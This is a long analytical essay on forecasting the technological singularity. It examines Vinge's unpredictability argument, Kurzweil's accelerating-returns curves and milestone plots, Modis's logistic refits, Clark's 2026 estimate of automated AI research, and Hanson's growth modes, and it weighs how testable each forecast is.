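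Vinge softened his position somewhat in his replies. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a milder one more plausible. The conscious part of a superhuman mind might be not much deeper than a person, but fed by vastly richer unconscious machinery, so that the whole might resemble a human being with extraordinarily good intuition. He reduced his position to saying that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress it brings would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted from this that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he noted that Vinge still liked the word.

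### Choices nobody can foresee

A tighter argument is that nobody can fully predict the decisions of an opponent who plays better than they do. If a weak chess player could predict every move a master would make, the weak player could make those moves and play as well as the master, and so would not be weak. Yudkowsky puts this reasoning under "event horizon" in his classification of singularity schools.

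The argument is valid, but it only rules out predicting every move. The weak player could still guess most of them, since many moves in chess are forced or obvious, and a master may need only a few surprising ones to win.

Yudkowsky answers that one can predict the master's win without predicting his moves. The prediction relies on knowing what the master wants and that he is good at getting it. Suppose the weak player writes down honest probabilities for each possible next move, and the master is then replaced by a machine that picks moves at random with those probabilities. The player is as uncertain about each move as before, but should now expect a much better chance of winning. The belief that the master is skilled therefore contains information about the result that the move probabilities don't.

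This leaves a good deal unpredictable, such as how the master will win, how long it will take and which pieces he will lose on the way. If two masters play each other, the result is unpredictable too. Above all, chess players know what counts as winning, because the rules define it. With a superhuman mind, somebody has to find out what it is trying to achieve, and its cleverness gives no clue to that. (In 1998 Yudkowsky was firmly on Vinge's side. To the question of what life would be like after the singularity, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.)

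Bostrom tried to supply the missing goals. He separated unpredictability from Vinge's two other claims, that progress will become extremely fast and that superintelligence will arrive, and thought it unfortunate that people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he expected economic reasoning to predict some of what they did. He also argued that because people will build the first one, they should be able to influence its values. If it were powerful enough to rearrange matter, it would then steer the world towards whatever it valued most. The future would therefore follow one of a fairly small number of "tracks" towards different outcomes, and forecasters could list the tracks by listing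 the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time.

Bostrom acknowledges that a forecaster might still not know which values will win, or what arrangement of matter would serve them best. His argument also assumes that the builders pass on their values without serious mistakes. He treated this as the normal case, but AI researchers are still working on how to do it.

His practical objection is harder to answer. If the singularity were strictly unpredictable, we could know nothing about the world after it, so nobody would have a reason to prefer one way of bringing it about to another. Vinge clearly did not believe this. His 1993 essay urges people to use their freedom to set the initial conditions, and he told Hanson that if the transition is slow, speculating about superhuman minds is a matter of life and death.

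### A new process behind the data

When critics complained about the word "singularity", Vinge explained that he had borrowed it from general relativity and mathematical modelling, where it can mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed. This is the regime-change argument applied to computer hardware, and it would hold even if superhuman minds were easy to imagine and their goals were publicly known. Economists make a similar argument, the Lucas critique, against applying relations fitted under one policy to another.

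Other contributors to the 1998 collection doubted that the change would be so large. Hanson pointed out that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems had also become harder. He argued that a gain in intelligence or speed lowers the cost of some kinds of production once, and so raises output once, but does not necessarily make output grow faster from then on. The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of much slower organisations.

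Finney replied to Hanson that computers might have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter yet, and that this would change once machines had thousands or millions of times the capacity of all human brains. Hanson supposed this for the sake of argument, but said that if the world's growth came to follow the growth of computing power, the doubling time would be about two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge.

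Hanson's evidence all comes from the time when people did the research, so it cannot show what happens once they no longer do it. It does show that a regime change need not speed up progress. If the old relation stops holding, the new process may be faster or slower than the old trend, and Vinge needed a further argument to say which.

Some constraints apply no matter who does the research. The physicist Michael Nielsen mentioned the ban on signalling faster than light, the impossibility of copying an unknown quantum state, and a computing problem that no efficient method can solve, even on a quantum computer. These limits rule out some futures but do not show when any of the others might happen. Nielsen conceded that they are "arguably not so interesting" and was unsure whether anyone could say much about politics or the economy.

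So a forecaster may still rely on physical limits after superhuman AI arrives, but no longer has grounds for extrapolating any trend that depended on human researchers. This is the most useful form of Vinge's claim, and it can be tested against a data series, unlike the forms about imagination and choice. If chip performance stayed within the old trend's prediction interval for years after machines took over the design work, the old relation would still hold.

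### Extrapolating up to the wall

Vinge used a trend to date the singularity and then declared that trends are worthless after it. This looks inconsistent, because if hardware curves are good enough to forecast as far as 2030, it is unclear why they should be useless for 2040.

The reply is that a model can be used to predict where it will fail. A steel spring extends in proportion to its load until the stress reaches a level at which steel deforms permanently. An engineer can use the rule of proportion to calculate which load will produce that stress. The calculation is consistent because it relies on the rule only up to that load, beyond which the rule fails. Vinge's argument has the same structure. It uses the hardware trend, which assumes human designers, to estimate a date by which machines might replace them, and after that date the assumption is false.

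However, the engineer knows the breaking point from tests that stretched steel samples until they deformed. Vinge had no such tests. Nobody had observed how much computing power machines need to replace designers, and the estimates at the 1992 workshop differed by a factor of ten million. The argument is consistent, but the date it produces depends on a guess about the brain's computing power.

A bigger difficulty is that Vinge also made forecasts about what would happen after the point where he said extrapolation stops. He wrote that the change would be "an exponential runaway", that developments people had expected in a million years would probably happen within a century, and that everything might be different in a month or two, or even a day or two. An engineer who knows the load at which the rule for a spring fails still doesn't know whether the spring will stretch or snap. Similarly,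 if nobody can know anything about what follows superhuman intelligence, Vinge could not know that the change would be fast.

In 1998 Vinge kept both claims by weakening the one about the wall. A rough forecast of speed doesn't require knowing the details, so someone who says only that progress will become less understandable can also say that it will be quick. But then other people may extrapolate beyond the wall too, provided that their intervals are wide enough. Hanson's description of the future suits this weaker position better than Vinge's, because Hanson's view "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a sharp horizon.

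### Which claims the wall could cover

A forecast of a singularity contains several claims, and the wall is relevant to only some of them.

| Claim | Vinge's version | Side of the wall | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Between 2005 and 2030 | Near | No superhuman intelligence by the end of 2030 |
| Onset | Probably unexpected, perhaps even by the researchers | Near | A gradual approach that researchers see coming |
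| Speed | Faster than any technical revolution so far | Far | Superhuman machines at work for decades without much change |
| Aftermath | "Completely unknowable", later "less understandable" | Far | Detailed forecasts from beforehand that come true |

Like any appeal to regime change, Vinge's claim that extrapolation stops at superhuman intelligence does not exempt the predicted date of its arrival from testing. Anyone still around could also measure the speed of the explosion, even though it comes after that point. The claim protects forecasters only on the aftermath, and only because those who make no predictions about it cannot get them wrong.

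Vagueness protects the forecast much better. In 1998 Vinge listed possible outcomes for planning purposes, and the failure case was that the singularity does not happen "or is not recognizable". If it can happen without anyone recognising it, no predicted date can be shown to be wrong. An audience member at a 1982 AI conference had already told him that a gentle version took place centuries ago. Sullivan similarly argued that companies are superhuman intelligences, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Hanson had hoped for a precise concept to criticise but gave up on finding one. As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes will come when there are superhumans, and would not defend his opinions about when or how fast.

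Vinge, like few other forecasters of an intelligence explosion, described in advance what the world would look like if he was wrong. In 1993 he wrote that if brains were far more powerful than most people thought, or if machine intelligence was impossible, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work. In 1998 he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware performance. Each doubling of hardware performance would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, and attempts to build anything more complex would collapse. He suggested watching whether programmers kept engineering software step by step or switched to less predictable, biological methods. If they switched, he thought that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe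 the most powerful systems in terms borrowed from animals.

These signs have mostly favored Vinge's forecast. Processor clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, but computing per dollar kept improving. Neural networks, which learn from examples rather than being programmed step by step, became the leading approach to AI after 2012, within the time he had allowed. This removes some of the reasons he gave for doubting his forecast, but it does little to show that superhuman intelligence will arrive by 2030, since AI could level off short of it without any of his warning signs appearing.

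### Scenarios in place of trends

In a talk to the computing association USENIX, Vinge (2005) told his audience not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", or any one grand projection. He recommended working out several credible scenarios and watching for symptoms of each, but admitted that this would not cover every surprise.

Vinge offered four scenarios, three of them based on possible futures for Moore's law. Growth might continue until a catastrophe destroyed the world's semiconductors, level off and leave programmers to maintain old software forever, or last long enough to produce the singularity. In the other scenario, governments use cheap computing to enforce the law everywhere.

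The Moore's law scenarios are in effect a comparison of functional forms, because a collapse, a levelling-off and continued exponential growth all fit the same past. With them, Vinge addressed the uncertainty about the curve that he had mostly passed over in 1993. But a set of scenarios without probabilities is almost impossible to refute. He did at least rank them, calling the singularity the most likely of those that were not disasters. In 1998, while calling it foolish to bet, he had posted a ranking that put a very sudden singularity first and no singularity at all second, the latter because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. He was expressing much more doubt there than when he said he would be surprised if the singularity came after 2030. His advice of 2005 also applies to the range of dates he had got from a trend.

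Vinge (2007) explored the failure case further in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, written for the Long Now Foundation. He imagined old nerds in care homes in 2040, asking where the singularity was. In this "Age of Failed Dreams", software projects fail so spectacularly that demand for better hardware dries up, and manufacturers slow down even though they have hit no physical barrier. (So far the opposite has happened. According to Genewein and colleagues, investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade.) Humanity might then return to a nuclear standoff, enter a long golden age or go through cycles of collapse and recovery. Vinge wanted self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance.

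Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. He chose to plan for a future without one because long-term thinking is, almost by definition, impractical if a singularity happens. This is a reasonable way to divide one's effort if nothing can be predicted beyond the arrival of superhuman intelligence. But if Bostrom was right that the choices of a superintelligence's makers shape what happens afterward, it is nearly backwards, because the plans made just before a singularity would have the longest-lasting effects.

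### Clark and Google DeepMind in 2026

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reached a position much like Vinge's in May 2026. In *Automating AI Research*, he gives a chance of about 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement, and a 30% chance for 2027. If it happens, he writes, the world will cross into "a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future".

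Clark thinks extrapolation stops earlier than Vinge does, at the automation of AI research, which might come before any machine is superhuman in general. He also uses different evidence. He assembles many test results, accepts that each has flaws, and relies on their common direction instead of fitting a curve to one measure. For example, Anthropic has asked successive models to speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher is expected to need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. On a test of reproducing published research from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

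As an extrapolation, this has an obvious gap, because the tests mostly measure engineering and Clark says it is not yet clear how much of research AI can automate. He handles this by judgement, and cites the need for creative ideas as his reason for not expecting the event in 2027. But the forecast is definite enough to score. If the event has not happened by the end of 2027, his figures imply a 43% chance that it will happen during 2028 (30 points out of the remaining 70). He has also said that a miss would lead him to conclude that the current approach to AI has some fundamental deficiency and needs human invention to go further. However, his wording of the event varies. At one point the system must be able to train its successor, and at another it is enough that it "could plausibly" build one, which would be much harder to check.

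The word "nearly" matters because Clark goes on to forecast some of what lies beyond the wall. He expects companies with many computers and few employees, AI-run firms that trade increasingly with one another, and bottlenecks where fast digital work meets slow physical processes such as drug trials. He also warns that small errors in passing on intended behaviour from one generation of AI to the next would compound. A method that is 99.9% accurate in each generation is about 95% accurate after 50 generations and 61% after 500. If he is right, Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligence will have its makers' values becomes less safe with every generation. The calculation is a warning rather than a forecast, because it assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way.

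Genewein and colleagues also admit that the future is unpredictable, but they try to find out how much can be said about it anyway. They use AGI for a system at roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI for one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Nobody could run this comparison, but it is a more definite standard than Vinge set.

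One way Genewein and colleagues approach ASI is by extending current trends. Better hardware (1.5 times a year), more investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times) multiply to about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Over ten years, that is a factor of ten billion. They also claim that if the cost of running a given AI workload falls by a factor of four each year, a job that costs a billion dollars today will cost a little under a thousand dollars in ten years. This forecast doesn't depend on superhuman AI, and one can hold it to the same standards as a cost forecast for solar panels. But they think the abilities of the best systems could grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between as compute increases, and perhaps faster still if AI speeds up AI research.

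The other approach is from above, by working out the theoretical limit of intelligence. It uses a score that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which adds up an agent's performance over all tasks that a computer could simulate:

score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the agent's expected reward on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simpler tasks count for more, and a task whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. An ideal agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. No computer can run AIXI, but mathematicians can use it to prove limits that apply to any ASI, such as the least data any intelligence could learn from.

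This answers the strongest form of Vinge's claim, because a mathematical limit holds whether or not anyone can imagine the minds subject to it. It does not help much with dates, because AIXI is so far above any existing system that knowing the limit still leaves open almost the whole range below it. Genewein and colleagues are certain that an ASI would not be all-powerful, and say that nobody can promise it would cure ageing or restore the climate.

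They advise using several models at once, following measurable indicators and revising often. They warn that under exponential or hyperbolic growth the margins of error widen so fast that a median forecast may be of little use. Their own estimate is that effective compute grows tenfold a year. If it grew fivefold instead, it would increase about ten million times in a decade, while twentyfold growth would increase it about ten trillion times, a difference of a factor of a million.

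## Kurzweil's accelerating milestones and the S-curve objection

Vinge came to distrust trend extrapolation, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil built his whole forecast on it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that every evolutionary process speeds up because each stage provides better tools for the next. He treats biological evolution and technology as a single such process. He defines the singularity as technological change so fast that it will look like a rupture in human history, but it is not a mathematical singularity, because growth rates stay finite. He also thinks people can already say meaningful things about life after it. Unlike Vinge, he does not set a point beyond which extrapolation fails, so the ordinary standards apply to his whole forecast.

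Kurzweil supports his law of accelerating returns with the falling price of computing and the dates of milestones in evolution and history. The milestones are better known, but his forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045 rest mainly on the price of computing.

### Computing prices and the two dates

Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 in constant dollars would buy for 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines of the 1890 US census. His points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth would make a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

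He explains this with a small model. Computing power is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. That alone gives exponential growth. But spending on computing also grows exponentially, at some rate b, so

dW/dt = a·e^(bt)·W

The percentage growth rate of W is then a·e^(bt), which grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. (The solution printed in his essay has t² in the exponent, which seems to be a mistake, because the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.) Double exponential growth eventually exceeds any exponential but stays finite at every date. On his fitted curve, the doubling time is about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023.

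Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing in about 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains in about 2049. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) adds predictions of software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, based on brain scans, and of a machine that passes the Turing test by the end of that decade. In the test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a stronger version, in which AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029.

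Kurzweil's date of 2045 marks a predicted billionfold increase in human intelligence through merging with machines. The newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity* shows roughly where the number comes from. If the growth of 1986 to 2007 continued, the world would be adding 10³⁵ operations per second of computing capacity each year by the mid-2040s, which is on the order of a billion times Kurzweil's figure for all human brains together. In 2045 the curve passes a threshold that Kurzweil chose, but the curve itself doesn't change. A threshold of a thousandfold or a trillionfold would have given a different year.

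Kurzweil says that even an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would move his dates by only a few years. This is a good reply to the problem with Vinge's forecast, as long as computing keeps doubling every year. An error of a factor of 1,000 would then move the dates by ten years, compared with 17 at the slower growth rate in Vinge's case.

Kurzweil's curve has so far been too steep. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, in Kurzweil's own data, computing power per $1,000 in 2023 was two orders of magnitude below the forecast. If the curve was right for 2000, the average doubling time since then has been about 18 months. That is still fast exponential growth, but the growth rate is no longer rising.

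### Why the milestone plot is straight

Kurzweil's milestone chart plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, from the origin of life, two billion years before the next event, to the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web.

Kurzweil chose these events himself, and recent events are easier to tell apart. A list made in 2005 can treat the personal computer and the Web as separate milestones, but two inventions made fourteen years apart in the Bronze Age would be combined into one entry or left out. Kurzweil answers that the pattern doesn't depend on his selection. He plots fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they form a thicker band along the same line.

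The physicist Theodore Modis had collected most of these lists. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he counts only twelve of the fifteen as independent. He had supplied the dates for one list himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class. Only Sagan's list gave dates for the whole period since the big bang, while the specialists covered the periods they studied.

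Everyone who compiled one of the fifteen lists lived in the twentieth century or later, so they may all share a bias toward recent events, which would remain even if the lists were independent. Modis himself writes that the whole pattern could arise just because fewer events stand out the further back one looks. When someone told him that he should have included Facebook, which was "just as important as the Internet", he wondered whether people in a thousand years would have heard of either.

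The axes also account for much of the line's straightness. The wait between a past event and the next one on the list cannot be longer than the time since the event, so no point can lie above the diagonal. A point can fall far below it only if the list contains two events very close together relative to their age. Compilers who want to cover all of history in a few dozen entries avoid such pairs. In Modis's combined list of 28 milestones, the wait is always between 35% and 90% of the time from the event to 2000. Points within that range have to look like a straight line on a chart that spans ten powers of ten.

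For this reason, the usual measure of fit, R², is of little use. It is the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, and a perfect fit scores 1. If the waits were scattered evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between a tenth of the time remaining and all of it, R² would still be about 0.99. Modis makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil's chart of the US economy, where R² was close to 1 even though a logistic curve fitted about three times better on a stricter measure.

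Events spaced evenly in time would have produced a horizontal line on the plot, showing no acceleration. But finding out which pattern is real would require a standard of importance that does not depend on when the compiler lived, and none of the lists has one.

If the line is taken at face value, it doesn't show exponential growth either. Waits proportional to the time before the present mean a hyperbola, with its blow-up date at the present. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, points out that Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential while drawing a hyperbola. Letting the blow-up date vary, he obtained the best fit to Modis's list with

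milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

and an R² of 0.999. The match with Kurzweil's 2029 is probably a coincidence, since the calculations have little in common, and the refit by Bellina and colleagues moved the date to 2058.

Extending Korotayev's formula gives a testable prediction. Each milestone falls about halfway between the previous one and 2029, the formula's blow-up date, so after the internet, dated 1995, the next ones fall in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Few people would name four events since 1995 on the scale of the invention of agriculture. Korotayev did not expect them; he reads the blow-up date as a sign that growth is near its turning point and will then slow.

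### Modis's logistic refit

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, had already concluded that change was about to slow. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the change each one brings is inversely proportional to the wait that follows. He then fitted curves to these amounts of change, using each milestone's number in the list instead of its date.

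An exponential fits well. It makes the change roughly double with each milestone, so each wait is about half the one before and infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time. The alternative is the slope of a logistic curve, which is bell-shaped and also looks exponential at the start. In his 2012 chapter, the two curves give these dates for the milestones after the internet:

| Milestone | Exponential | Logistic |
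|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The logistic curve fit only slightly better than the exponential, and Modis calls this a weak argument. He relied more on the two curves' forecasts. The exponential implied a new milestone every six days by 2022, while the logistic curve had the rate of change peaking in the mid-1990s.

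This is a fair out-of-sample test, and the exponential failed it. Modis later observed in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* that none of the first three milestones in the exponential forecast had appeared, and he still expected the next milestone around 2033. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, changes the count by treating AI as a milestone comparable to the internet, and expects the next one in 2050–2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates the AI milestone to 2023, fourteen years later than the exponential forecast and ten years earlier than the logistic one.

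The new paper uses a shorter list of 14 milestones that begins with fire, and it puts the peak of change between the internet and AI instead of in the 1990s. Modis also forecasts that AI will bring slightly more change than the internet. By his definition, this only means that the gap between AI and the next milestone will be slightly shorter than the 28-year gap before AI. Nobody can check the claim until that milestone arrives, and somebody will have to decide what counts as one, so his forecast is as vulnerable to hindsight as Kurzweil's.

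Modis's logistic fits have also failed elsewhere. In 2012 he announced that the internet rush was over for the time being, and predicted that use outside the United States and the European Union would reach a ceiling of 33% of the population within ten years. By 2022 about two thirds of the world's population was online. He allowed for a later wave of growth, but expected a decade of stagnation first.

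### Early data and the height of the ceiling

These errors are hard to avoid because a logistic curve contains almost no information about its ceiling until the curve gets fairly close to it. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 could grow exponentially, or it could follow a logistic curve with the same initial growth and a ceiling of 1,000.

| Doublings | Exponential | Logistic | Shortfall |
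|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 1% |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 6% |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 34% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |

The logistic curve's percentage shortfall from the exponential almost exactly equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. After six doublings, it is at 6% of its ceiling and 6% below the exponential. If the measurements scatter by 10%, the curves are hard to separate until the logistic reaches a tenth of its ceiling, when the exponential is only about three doublings from that level. A real forecaster has a harder task, because they must also estimate the growth rate, and a slightly slower exponential would account for part of the difference.

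Modis uses the same arithmetic to argue that the ceiling is near. He says a trend starts to have a serious impact on society when it reaches 7% to 13% of its ceiling, so at most a fourteenfold increase remains. He takes these percentages from US oil production, world population and Moore's law. But he chose cases that had levelled off or that he expected to level off, and for Moore's law he forced the curve to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s. If no bend is visible, we can conclude only that the ceiling, which could be twenty or a billion times the present level, is not close.

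His population fits are a better example than the invented numbers. A logistic curve fitted to the figures since 1950 gives a ceiling of about 9 billion people. Another, fitted to two thousand years of estimates, gives a ceiling nearly 200 times as high, 1,750 billion by the year 2700.

### Chains of S-curves

Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve. In his account, a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limit, so overall growth remains exponential. Computing had already passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors before integrated circuits, and he expected Moore's law to give way to three-dimensional circuits by 2019. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had picked points to fit his curves, Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that adding more machines to the chart only makes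 the cascade of S-curves clearer.

Kurzweil answers the simple objection that all exponentials must end soon by pointing out that a new computing technology has replaced the old one four times. That is a better record than most forecasts have, and computing per dollar has kept improving since 2001, though more slowly than his curve. But the record doesn't show that a fifth or sixth replacement will be ready in time.

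Modis replies that chains of S-curves also level off, because a larger S-curve encloses them. In his model, the individual curves last longest in the middle of the large one and shorten towards its end. He gives the example of a worker loading computers onto trucks who notices that the product names change three times as often as before. The worker could infer that the technology is about 87% exhausted, while Kurzweil would take the shorter product cycles as a sign of acceleration. The worker's inference is valid only if the larger S-curve exists, which is the point in dispute.

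Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied a chain of this kind to AI. They added up three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research, and fitted the sum to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The midpoints of the waves fall in 1957, 1993 and 2024. From this they conclude that the current wave is now at its fastest, that it will fade around 2035–2040, and that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. A fit to the number of AI papers posted on a preprint server gave similar dates.

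The sum of logistic curves fitted the total much better than a single logistic or an exponential did. But a curve from the study of financial crashes, which normally has a critical date built in, fitted almost as well. It scored 168.9 on the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters (lower is better), against 168.6 for the sum of logistics. The sum of logistics had smaller percentage errors, and its advantage was clearer on academic systems alone. Still, the total does not rule out a curve that breaks down at a finite date.

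Jin and colleagues use "cross-validation" to mean fitting other data sets, not forecasting years left out of the fit. Their counts measure activity rather than ability, so the largest advance could come in a year with fewer new systems. More fundamentally, a chain fitted to the past contains only waves that have already begun, so its extension must level off when the last of them does. Jin and colleagues accept this by making their forecast conditional on no fundamental breakthrough occurring. Kurzweil's forecast assumes that one will occur, and neither model estimates its probability.

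### Speed and intelligence

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh objects to inferring gains in intelligence from gains in hardware. He borrows Vinge's example of a dog, which would still be unlikely to play chess if it thought faster. Human intelligence also depends on years of training and experience, which faster hardware does not obviously replace. A chart of calculations per dollar can therefore be accurate without showing anything about intelligence.

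Kurzweil concedes part of this, calling hardware necessary but not sufficient. He also argued that people could copy the brain's design once scanners, and eventually tiny robots in the bloodstream, had mapped it in enough detail. Developers instead built the leading AI systems by training neural networks on huge amounts of text. Kurzweil partly foresaw this, since he expected computers to read the world's literature for themselves in the 2010s. The hardware trend mattered more than Walsh's dog example suggests, because larger networks needed more computing power, but Kurzweil's curve could not be used to predict how much ability a given amount of computing would produce.

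Walsh thinks a stronger argument is that being good at a task differs from being able to improve one's own learning. In 2016 he could say that deep learning had become good at recognising speech without improving deep learning itself. This is less true now that AI models speed up the training of other models, as in the tests Clark describes, though people still direct most of that work. Walsh also warned that the difficulty of the remaining problems may grow faster than the ability of the systems trying to solve them. He expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow.

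### The record of dated predictions

Kurzweil's 2029 is one of many dates predicted for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong (not the forecasting researcher of the same surname) and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 AI predictions going back to 1950. Of the 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI, more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found no clear difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts, or between recent predictions and old ones that had already failed.

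In 2005, Kurzweil's date was 24 years away, which is typical of such forecasts. The pattern gives some support to Kevin Kelly's argument, in his Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, that a singularity will always appear to be about to happen. An exponential looks the same from every point along it, with a nearly flat past and a steep future. But Kurzweil has kept the same date for more than twenty years, so his forecast can be proved wrong when that date arrives, unlike a forecast whose date keeps being pushed back.

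Critics often suspect that people predict the singularity for just before the end of their own lives, so that they will live to benefit from it. This is called the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala compared the predicted dates with the predictors' life expectancies and found no such clustering, so the law may describe a few individuals but does not explain the dates in general.

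Kurzweil's other predictions offer a more direct test. In 1999 he published long lists of them for 2009, 2019 and 2029. He later judged 86% of those for 2009 to be correct or essentially correct, but volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong rated only about four in ten as true or weakly true. They rated more than half of the 2019 predictions as outright false. The volunteers' grades are subjective too, but they had less at stake. Accuracy fell between the ten-year and twenty-year predictions, as one would expect if errors grow with distance, and the 2029 predictions were made thirty years ahead.

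In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran an easier version with five-minute conversations, in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. If that version counts, a machine passed four years before Kurzweil's date. But *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes the forecast as saying that an AI will be able to do everything any human being can do by 2029, and no system has come close to showing that.

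## Hanson against Yudkowsky on which past cases count

Kurzweil drew a single trend through the arrival of superhuman AI. The economist Robin Hanson, one of Vinge's critics in 1998, instead uses breaks in the trend as his data. If the world economy has suddenly sped up several times before, a forecaster can measure how large the jumps were and how much the economy grew between them. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that we can't learn much from those jumps about an AI that redesigns itself, because they have too little in common with it. The two debated this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Both expected growth far faster than today's, and they disagreed mostly about what justifies that expectation.

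### Growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. Nobody measured output for most of that span, so the economist Brad De Long had inferred it from population estimates. Hanson describes the record as a sequence of growth modes. Within a mode, output doubles at fixed intervals and never becomes infinite. The growth rate rises only when a faster mode takes over. He adds an earlier mode from biology, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years.

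He tried two ways of joining the modes. One simply adds the exponentials together. The other, which he prefers, combines an old mode x with a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where the number a sets how abrupt the changeover is. With a at 1 this is plain addition, a larger a gives a sharper switch, and a small a gives a slow blend. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers competed with hunters for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other along. This version gives the following modes.

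| Mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

Hanson assumes that the next mode's speed-up will resemble one of these three. Dividing 6.3 years by each gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. To estimate when the next mode will begin, he counts how many times output doubled during each mode. Hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6. If industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1996 or 1976, respectively. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the next mode will arrive in 2072.

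### What three jumps can support

Three jumps are very little evidence for a forecast. The usual formula for a prediction interval, which treats them as draws from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, gives a 95% range of about three days to eight weeks for the next doubling time. That is wider than Hanson's range but still narrow. However, the first jump compares the size of brains with the size of an economy, and Hanson warns that these are not directly comparable. With only the other two jumps, the range runs from about fifty minutes to about twelve years. The upper end is longer than the industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years, so on this evidence the next mode might not be faster at all.

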